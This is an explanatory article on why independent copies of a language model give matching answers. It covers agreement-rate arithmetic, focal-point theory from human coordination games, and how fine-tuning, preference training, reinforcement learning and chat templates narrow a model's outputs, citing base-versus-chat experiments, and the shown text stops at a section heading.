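# Why Copies of a Language Model Agree: Narrowed Outputs from Post-Training or Strategic Reasoning

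## What it means for copies of a model to agree

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. A company that offers such a model to the public runs many copies of it at once. The copies are separate runs that use the same weights, the numbers set by training, but share no memory and cannot communicate.

Copies of a model often give the same answer to an open-ended prompt, such as a request to name any city in the world. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two copies matched 72 percent of the time on average when the instructions offered a reward for matching, compared with 31 percent for pairs of people. Such agreement helps agents that cannot communicate settle on one option, but it does harm when competing firms screen job applicants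 with the same model, because a mistake at one firm recurs at the others.

It is less clear why copies match so often. Training may have left the model with only a few likely answers, or a copy may work out what another copy would choose and choose that. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the question changes or the reward for matching is removed. Telling them apart requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

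### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If several texts give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "I choose Paris", the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities.

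A prompt fixes a probability distribution over answers, and each copy's answer is one draw from it. Two copies with the same prompt draw from the same distribution, and neither draw affects the other. This also holds for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of "Paris" is then the total probability of all the chains that end in "Paris". Whether a model reasons carefully about its partner or gives a habitual answer, an observer who sees only the answers sees draws from a distribution with more or less of its weight on one option.

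The operator can reshape the distribution with a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. For an answer one token long, this is the same as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent at temperature 1. The probabilities become about 91, 7 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and about 52, 28 and 20 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable (modal) answer, so copies with the same prompt match unless small numerical differences between machines change the result.

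Temperature affects how often copies agree, but it does not explain the whole gap between models and people. Ballestero and colleagues ran ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures that each allowed. Copies matched more often at the lowest setting than at the highest, whatever the instructions, but even at the highest setting, copies with a reason to match did so more often than people.

### Base models, chat models and post-training

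Training shapes the distribution in two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust the weights over a very large body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, whose probabilities reflect how text of a given kind tends to continue. Given "Name a colour.", a base model may well continue with another quiz question or part of a worksheet instead of an answer.

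Developers make the chat model that people use by post-training a pretrained model. Post-training includes everything they do to the weights after pretraining.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect instructions together with example answers, and train the model to imitate the answers.
- **Preference training.** People, or a judge model standing in for them, compare answers to the same prompt, and training shifts probability toward the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by way of a separate reward model that predicts the preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and works on the compared pairs themselves.
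- **Further reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or code, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Much of the long written reasoning in recent models comes from this stage.

Post-training does not directly train copies of a model to agree, since a training example normally involves one model and one prompt, with no second copy to agree with. Agreement can still increase as a by-product if training shifts probability from many acceptable answers to a few. This drop in the variety of a model's answers to one prompt is called narrowing. Researchers also call it homogenization, diversity collapse or mode collapse.

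### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent runs give the same answer. Two copies match if both give the first answer, or both the second, and so on down the list. Because the draws are independent, the chance that both give an answer with probability p is p times p. Adding these up gives

agreement rate = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the chance that two independently sampled answers match is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. With ten equally likely answers, it is ten times 0.01, or 0.10. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the collision probability and states that with K possible answers it is at least 1/K, and equals 1/K only when all K are equally likely.

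This sum depends mostly on the probability of the most likely answer. The agreement rate can never exceed that probability or fall below its square. If two copies match 72 percent of the time on some question, the model must give one particular answer to it at least 72 percent of the time.

Copies do not always receive identical prompts. One may have a different user's name in its instructions, or the same options in another order. Ballestero and colleagues therefore define the agreement rate more generally as the inner product of two answer distributions, which is the sum over all answers of the probability under one prompt times the probability under the other. For example, one prompt might yield answers A, B and C at 70, 20 and 10 percent, and a reworded prompt might yield them at 20, 70 and 10. Two copies given the same prompt, whichever it is, would agree 54 percent of the time, but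 two copies given different prompts would agree only 29 percent of the time (0.14 + 0.14 + 0.01). Copies with narrow answer distributions can therefore still disagree often if rewording the prompt changes the most likely answer.

An agreement rate also means little without the number of options. Two copies that each flip a fair coin match half the time just by chance. To correct for this, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, multiply the rate by the number of options, so that random choice always scores 1. This doesn't work for open questions like "name a city", where the number of options is unknown, so researchers have to compare the rate with that of people or with the rate in another condition.

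Experimenters seldom see the full distribution of answers, so they estimate the agreement rate by running the model repeatedly and counting matching pairs. If 50 runs give 35 answers of one kind, 10 of another and 5 of a third, then 1,300 of the 2,450 ordered pairs of different runs match, and the estimate is 0.53. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) uses this estimator on model outputs and shows that it is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions. The inverse of the agreement rate can be read as an effective number of outcomes. A rate of 0.10 corresponds to ten equally likely answers, while a rate of 0.54 corresponds to about 1.9, even though the model in the example has three answers available. Experimenters must also decide which answers count as the same. Ballestero and colleagues merged plurals with singulars, and alternative names for the same thing, before they counted.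 The rates would otherwise have been lower.

The discussion so far covers two copies making a single choice. The chance that all copies agree falls quickly as the group grows, because for k copies it is the sum of each answer's probability raised to the power k.

| Answer probabilities | Two copies match | Ten copies all match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 98% | 90% |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 35% |
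| 70%, 20% and 10% | 54% | 3% |
| Ten answers at 10% each | 10% | one in a billion |

If a model gives one answer nine times in ten, two of its copies will usually agree, but ten copies will be unanimous only about a third of the time. In another 39 percent of cases, exactly one copy dissents. That makes the task fail if all ten must go to the same place, but not if a majority is enough.

Full agreement also becomes unlikely when just two copies do a long task. If they face ten independent choices and match on each with probability 0.72, they match on all ten with probability 0.72 to the tenth power, roughly 4 percent. If the rate varies between choices but averages 0.72, the figure is lower, because a product of factors with a fixed sum is largest when the factors are equal. Choices in real tasks aren't independent, and earlier choices can make agreement on later ones more or less likely.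 Copies that agree on a plan may also agree on most of its steps. But each copy's earlier output becomes part of its later prompt, so after the first mismatch the copies are drawing from different distributions.

### Focal points and the routes to a match

People face the same problem when they must coordinate without talking, and economists studied it long before language models existed. This research starts with *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. Thomas Schelling gave a series of puzzles to what he admitted was an unscientific sample of respondents. In the simplest, two partners each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they name the same one. The prize is the same whether they match on heads or tails, so payoffs alone give them no basis for doing better than choosing at random, which wins 50 percent of the time. Of Schelling's respondents, 36 chose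 heads and 6 chose tails. Two of them picked at random would match about 75 percent of the time.

Heads is a focal point, an option that players who cannot communicate choose because it stands out to all of them. This quality is called salience. Schelling thought it could come from almost anything the players have in common, including precedent, symmetry, and what they know about each other. He attributed the success of heads to a kind of conventional priority, like that of A over B. He also stressed uniqueness, since a couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the "lost and found" if the store has several.

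The economists Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran the first controlled experiments on how salience leads to a match. They distinguished three routes in *Focal points in pure coordination games* (1994) and related papers, and Janssen sets these out in a survey of the field, *Focal Points* (1997). In the coin game, the routes work as follows.

With primary salience, a player writes down whatever comes to mind first, without considering the partner. The stock phrase is "heads or tails", so heads comes to mind. With secondary salience, the player writes down what they think will come to the partner's mind first, so someone who prefers tails would still write heads. With Schelling salience, the player looks for rules that would produce a match if both players followed them, such as "pick the side mentioned first in the phrase", and chooses the one most likely to succeed.

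That last route is less reliable in the coin game. A player might equally adopt the rule "take the side that does not stand out", which also singles out exactly one answer when there are two options. Janssen describes how this symmetry caused trouble for attempts to derive focal points from pure rationality. With three or more options the symmetry often disappears, because only one option stands out and the opposite rule leaves several to choose from.

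In the coin game, all three routes lead to heads, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish players who reasoned about each other from players who did not. The New Republic's *Psychologists know how to predict coin tosses* reports experiments in which Maya Bar-Hillel and her team asked 248 people, who had no partner to match, to predict coin tosses. When the instructions said to enter H for heads, 87 percent began with heads. Two such people would match on that first toss about 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than Schelling's respondents, who were trying to match. The tasks and samples differ, so the comparison cannot measure how much trying to match raises the rate, but it shows that a rate of 75 percent can arise without strategic thought.

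The experiment also shows that people's first choice can depend on how the instructions are worded. When the instructions said to enter T for tails, 69 percent began with tails. Two people, one from each group, would match about 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two coin tosses.

In other games, the routes lead to different answers. Schelling found that people asked to pick any positive number favour numbers like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When they have to pick the same number as everybody else, the most common choice by far is 1, with two fifths of the answers in his sample. Several numbers are popular, but 1 stands out as the smallest positive whole number. The request to match changes people's answers, which is hard to explain by habit.

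This suggests a general remedy, which is to ask the same question of people who have a reason to match and people who do not. Mehta and colleagues did this. Participants who were trying to match did so with probability 0.80 when naming a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year, and Janssen reports that people who only had to give an answer matched much less often. He concludes that secondary or Schelling salience guided the players and primary salience did not. The gap between the two conditions shows that first thoughts do not explain all of the agreement, but it does not rule out primary salience, because first thoughts may still have produced some of the agreement in both.

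The two strategic routes have proved difficult to separate even in people. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that tested two theories of coordination. Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination by shared beliefs about the players' unreflective inclinations, which is close to secondary salience. The theory of team reasoning credits the players with a non-standard form of reasoning and is closer to Schelling's idea. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The philosopher David Lewis had already suggested in 1969 that the likeliest explanation is a mixture, in which some people choose the salient option as a last resort and some choose it because they expect others to. Sugden quotes the passage in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*.

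### Where the agreement of copies could come from

For copies of a language model the candidate sources are pretraining, post-training, and reasoning about the other copy.

Pretraining alone could make copies agree. Written English almost always puts heads before tails, and a base model that has learned this pattern will lean toward heads even before instruction tuning. Post-training could then turn a mild preference into a near certainty, or change which answer is most likely. Both stages would operate through something like primary salience and produce default agreement, meaning agreement between copies that have no reason to match. Comparing a base model with its chat version on the same question, with no partner mentioned in the prompt, should show how much post-training added.

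Copies can reason about each other only if the prompt mentions another copy. The evidence for such reasoning is strategic agreement, which is the change in the agreement rate when copies learn that matching, or differing, earns a reward. To match, each copy can simply work out which answer is most probable and give that one instead of sampling. For the earlier model with answers at 70, 20 and 10 percent, this raises the agreement rate from 0.54 to 1. Human players can get stuck in a long chain of guesses about each other's guesses, but copies may rarely face this problem, because a copy that correctly identifies its own most likely answer has also identified its partner's.

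The same example shows why the change in the rate is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A model with a default agreement of 0.95 can gain at most five percentage points from a reward for matching, however well it reasons. A copy may also think at length about its partner and then give the answer it would have given anyway, which leaves the rate unchanged. A small change is therefore weak evidence that no reasoning took place. A large change is better evidence that the reward mattered, but it doesn't show whether the copies guessed at each other's habits or looked for an option that stood out as the obvious solution.

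## How post-training concentrates a model's answers

Each stage of post-training changes the probabilities of answers by its own rule. For most stages, the rule is simple enough that a small example shows how it affects the agreement rate.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions of answers in the examples. Suppose that 60 percent of the example answers to "name a European capital" are Paris and 40 percent are Rome. A model that gives Paris probability q, and Rome the rest, has a loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). The derivative is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.67. At q = 0.9, the loss is lower on the Paris examples but much higher on the Rome ones, and the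 average is 0.98.

In the ideal case, the agreement rate after SFT is the chance that two randomly drawn examples match, which is 0.52 here. This chance depends on who wrote the examples. If three writers contribute equally and each always names one capital that the others never name, a model that fits their pooled answers has an agreement rate of 0.33. If the developers hire only one of the three, the rate is 1.

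Developers often take example answers from another language model, so a single source produces a very large number of examples. If this teacher is the earlier model with answers at 70, 20 and 10 percent, and developers sample from it at temperature 0.5 to get cleaner text, those answers make up about 91, 7 and 2 percent of the examples. A student model that fits the examples perfectly has an agreement rate of 0.83 at temperature 1, compared with 0.54 for the teacher at the same temperature.

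Favourites of this kind can sometimes be traced to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a familiar pairing in machine-written stories, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

In real training sets, unlike the ideal case, most prompts come with a single example answer. For such a prompt taken alone, the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on that answer, even if many others would have been fine. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite this as one reason why SFT can reduce variety. The main thing limiting this effect is that the same weights must also fit thousands of related prompts with different answers. This limit weakens if developers train on the same data many times and the model memorises individual examples.

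SFT also raises agreement when the model has no favourite answer. Suppose a base model continues "Name a colour." with a colour only 20 percent of the time, choosing evenly among ten, and otherwise writes one of a huge number of other continuations. Two runs then give the same colour in 0.4 percent of cases. If SFT teaches the model to always answer with a colour, the rate rises to 10 percent, even if the model still chooses evenly among the ten.

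The SFT loss does not inherently make a model's outputs less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of fine-tuned models' outputs with that of the data they were supposed to match. Some models' outputs were too uniform and others too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to the variety in the data.

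### Preference training

In RLHF, let r(y) be the reward model's score for answer y. If developers maximised the average reward and nothing else, the best possible model would give only top-scoring answers, and in practice it would often exploit the reward model's mistakes with strange text. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes the reinforcement learning step in these terms. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the new probability of each answer divided by its reference probability, and averages over answers from the new model. Training then maximises

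average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best distribution follows from a short argument. Write π(y) for the new probability of answer y and π_ref(y) for its reference probability. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. So log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, which means that

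π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that this is the only maximum. DPO aims at the same distribution.

Four answers with reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 give an agreement rate of about 0.26. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.2 higher than the others and β is 0.1, the first answer's probability grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, relative to the others. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.76, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the agreement rate rises to 0.60. The effect of a given reward difference depends strongly on β.

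| β | Probability of the first answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

Preference training can change which answer is most likely. If the last answer has the advantage of 0.2 instead, with β back at 0.1, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.65 and the agreement rate becomes 0.46. Training can also spread probability more evenly across the answers, because a small advantage for an unlikely answer can raise it to the level of a likely one. Here an advantage of about 0.04 for the last answer would make it as probable as the first.

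When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for any β. The agreement rate can still rise if training removes bad answers. If the first three answers in the example are equally good and the fourth is much worse, a small β raises the probabilities of the good answers to about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The agreement rate rises from 0.26 to 0.34, even though training doesn't favor any good answer over the others.

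### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the training objective itself causes the loss of variety, which researchers often attribute to imperfect training, such as too little exploration or a poor choice of penalty. They found that under common settings, even unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would produce a distribution with a single peak. They call a distribution "multimodal" only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and there are two common ways to fall short of that standard.

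One way post-training concentrates a model's answers is through a weak penalty combined with slightly unequal rewards. The relative probability of two answers depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable at a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value. A reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so some answer will usually have such an edge, even if no person would notice the difference in quality.

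Answers can also be concentrated when rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favors one answer. Suppose two correct solutions both earn a reward of 1, but the reference model produces one a thousand times as often as the other. The optimum keeps that ratio, even if β is lowered.

The formula also predicts the β at which a model will switch from one peak to another, and GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation. One region had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference. For these values, the formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the model favored the more likely region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.10.

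Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They trained one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and they worried that the first would settle on a single kind of error. They point out that an exponential is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the penalty prevents the model from putting all its probability on one answer or just a few.

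Both results are correct and compatible, since they concern different properties. At β = 0.05 in the table above, every answer remains possible, yet two copies match 92 percent of the time. Agreement depends on the top answer's probability, which can still be close to 1 when every other answer is guaranteed a probability above zero. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty weakens.

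*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that chat models told to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls, which implies an agreement rate of at least 0.88. On some prompts, the options' scores differed by more than 14 units on the natural-log scale, a ratio of over a million to one. If the options started with equal probabilities, a reward advantage of 1.4 would produce a 14-unit gap at β = 0.1, and an advantage of 0.014 would be enough at β = 0.001. The paper links the gap to instruction tuning. A gap this large is consistent with the formula, but narrow SFT data could also produce it.

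### Raters who favour familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, even for a prompt like "name a city", where they have no obvious reason to score one above the other. The paper calls this typicality bias. It fits findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Preference training would then turn the raters' small bias into a model that consistently favors typical answers.

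They model the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this into the formula for the optimum, with the base model as reference, gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true usefulness of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If all the answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which is equivalent to sampling at a lower temperature. When α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The agreement rate rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

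This mechanism keeps the base model's ranking of answers, whereas a reward for one particular answer can change it. Copies therefore converge on the answer that was already most probable under the base model. A better reward model does not remove the effect, since one that predicts the raters perfectly will reproduce their bias, and so will one trained on more ratings from the same people.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far from zero statistically. Raising a response's relative typicality from one standard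 deviation below average to one above increased its chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical control for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

However, a clear and well-organised response may be both more probable and more helpful even when it is no more correct, in which case part of the measured α reflects quality that the correctness rating missed. The value 0.57 also can't be put straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using it anyway at β = 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7 and an agreement rate of about 0.93 for the answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The data support the direction of the effect much better than any particular size, and they come from full written responses,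 not one-word choices.

A second check tested whether five base models, which had not gone through preference training, assigned higher probability to the preferred responses in four preference datasets. They did so in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is weaker evidence because the pairs were not matched on correctness, and a base model may assign higher probability to good answers. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings.

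### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

When a program can check an answer, the reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that always gives the same correct solution then earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its answers over a hundred correct solutions. Dymetman describes this as a degeneracy of the objective, since every distribution that contains only correct answers earns the same average reward. Which of these distributions a model ends up with therefore depends on how training proceeds.

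Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the path that training takes. In their simplified setting, each outcome has its own score, the model converts the scores to probabilities, and training moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward fastest. The score of outcome i then grows at the rate

pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

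The factor pᵢ appears because a model learns only from the answers it samples. A correct answer that it samples often is reinforced more often than an equally correct one that it samples rarely, so it becomes even more common.

A small case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40 percent of the time, another correct answer 30 percent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The average reward is 0.7, so each correct answer is 0.3 above average. The first score grows at a rate of 0.12 and the second at 0.09. Following the equation forward gives these distributions:

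| Wrong answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 1% | 71% | 28% | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 85% | 15% | 0.74 |

If training had only removed the wrong answer and kept the ratio of the other two, those two would have ended at 57 and 43 percent, with an agreement rate of 0.51. The KL-penalised optimum approaches this split for small β. According to RLHF Book, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, so the case without it is realistic.

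With equal rewards, the ratio grows much more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe. As the errors disappear, the average reward approaches 1, so neither correct answer is far above average and the scores almost stop changing. Sinha and colleagues also describe the collapse as inevitable, and the ratio in the example does grow without limit, but the later stages take so long that a real training run might end well before them.

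In one of their experiments, a program moved through a grid toward either of two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm they tested, found both end points early but still finished with nearly 100 percent of its runs at the one with 35 paths. A language model can likewise reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, so an answer with many routes starts with an advantage unrelated to its quality.

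Sinha and colleagues then trained language models on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what share of the set the models could produce. After ordinary GRPO, the models recovered 16 percent of the valid causal graphs, 32 percent of the valid block structures and 10 percent of the valid logical programs. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the current batch, which cancels the factor pᵢ, the shares rose to 44, 90 and 61 percent. Both versions included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, so the penalty was not enough to preserve variety under ordinary GRPO.

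One reason may be that a real model cannot always represent the distribution given by the formula. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. His model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can copy the first symbol to the end only by repeating it throughout. At β = 0.2, 97 percent of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222, giving an agreement rate of about 0.46. At β = 0.1, 97 percent was on 000 alone, giving a rate of about 0.94. Models of this kind can represent distributions much closer to the ideal one, but those distributions produce more wrong answers, and when the penalty is weak, wrong answers count for more than lost variety. Even a model that could represent the ideal distribution collapsed in his tests when the penalty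 was weak enough, because of the path training took from its starting point.

This applies directly to tasks whose answers a program can check. No program can mark "Lisbon" as the correct reply to "name any city", so training on mathematics and code can affect such choices only indirectly, through shared weights. The equations do not give the size of this indirect effect.

### The chat template

Chat software usually wraps the user's instruction in a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. SFT uses the same markers in nearly every example, so they may come to cue the narrow style of the training answers.

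Yun and colleagues tested this on five chat models of modest size, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt format, comparing the full template with the instruction alone. Six of the nine tasks used commonsense questions and unfinished stories. For these, the models gave ten responses to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For the other three tasks, each model produced 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, and GPT-4o extracted a label from each, such as its topic or title. The researchers then computed the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the labels are more evenly spread.

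The bare instruction gave more varied output than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama, the average distance between completions of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it, and the entropy of its book recommendations was 1.49 with the template and 4.03 without it. The entropy of Qwen's travel recommendations also rose from 1.02 to 3.37 without the template, but its news and book recommendations were slightly more varied with it. Some reported entropies exceed 4 although the paper defines entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, so these figures are safest for comparing formats within one task.

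Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, as did removing them and leaving the plain words "user" and "assistant". This suggests that the model responds to the layout of a conversation and not just to particular symbols. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking for creativity inside the template had mixed results. In a smaller Llama model, it raised the entropy of news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 of the bare instruction, but cut the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

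A model given an instruction without its usual template may fail to do the task. To see whether format and variety could be separated, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B model on the same instructions in different formats. When they used the template in training but not in testing, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39 to 24 percent. A model trained and tested without any template scored 44 percent, and its answers to factual questions were more varied (0.72, against 0.50 for the template model). Since the training examples were the same, their content cannot be the whole cause of the narrowing.

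The result was less clear for book recommendations, the task most like a coordination game, in which a model names one item from a large set. In the retrained models, recommendations were more varied with the template (4.41) than with the bare instruction (3.66) or after training without a template (3.93). The experiment also did not measure how often two runs gave exactly the same answer. Even so, the experiment complicates comparisons of a base model with its chat version. Researchers usually give the base model plain text and the chat model its template, so a difference in agreement can come from the format as well as the weights.

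## Base and chat models compared on random choices and in games

To measure how much post-training narrows a model's answers, researchers compare a base model with its own chat version. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early comparison by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reported that OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-002 put most of its probability on very few answers to questions that have many acceptable ones, such as a request for a random number. The company's base model spread its answers more widely. Janus first attributed this difference to RLHF, but corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had tuned the model without it.

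In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained models by SFT and by RLHF on the same tasks and found that RLHF made the outputs less varied than SFT did. Because this result is relative to SFT, it doesn't show how much variety SFT itself removes.

Later studies used the base model as the baseline, and several gave models tasks where probability theory determines how much answers should vary. If a model picks a random integer from 0 to 10, each of the 11 should be equally likely, and two copies should choose the same one about 9 percent of the time.

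### Random numbers, hiding places and rock-paper-scissors

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four tuned versions. One was Llama-Instruct, Meta's own chat model. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe: one after SFT, one after SFT and DPO, and one after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. Each model came in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) weights.

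The researchers asked every model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to choosing evenly. The tuned models' chi-squared scores, which measure distance from an even spread, were roughly ten or more times higher, largely because they overused 7. Llama-Instruct answered 7 more than half the time, so two copies of it would give the same answer more than a quarter of the time.

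The base models' most common answer was also 7, though by a much smaller margin, so the preference probably began in pretraining, and tuning enlarged it. Among the tuned models, the SFT version stayed closest to an even spread. Every 70B model, including the base model, did worse than its 8B counterpart.

West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in a single answer. Here the tuned models used the numbers much more evenly, and at 70B the three Tulu versions did better than the base model. The tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. A random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repeats, and only about one list in 650 contains none. The base models' lists resembled random ones, but every tuned model most often produced lists with no repeats.

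A list that uses almost every number once necessarily uses the numbers about equally often, but another copy may still write the same list. In Llama-Instruct and the two later Tulu versions, which numbers were likely depended strongly on the position in the list, and this makes such matches more likely.

Predictable players do badly at rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek. In both games, each model played against a program that had access to the model's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program countered the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the model hid in one of seven places, and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds.

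| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | +71.4 | +71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

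The base models were the hardest to exploit in both games and at both sizes, though they too fell well short of random play. In hide and seek, more than half of the drop from the base model to the full Tulu recipe had happened by the end of SFT.

The hide-and-seek results also give bounds on how often two copies would agree. The program found the 70B Llama-Instruct in 69 percent of rounds, so two copies with the same game history would hide in the same place at least 48 percent of the time (0.69 squared). The program found the 70B base model in only 24.5 percent of rounds. If the program correctly identified the base model's most likely hiding place, two base copies would match at most 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random hiding.

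A model's predictability also changed during play. In rock-paper-scissors, the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability near one half, while the 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes became almost certain of its move. All the tuned models favored a single move more strongly after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models showed no consistent pattern. Agreement between copies can therefore depend on the results of earlier rounds, even when the options stay the same.

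The narrowing also appears in poems. West and Potts printed five poems about sleep from each of three 70B models: the base model, Llama-Instruct and the complete Tulu version. All five by Llama-Instruct begin with "Softly", while the base model's five each begin with a different word.

### Which habits tuning adds

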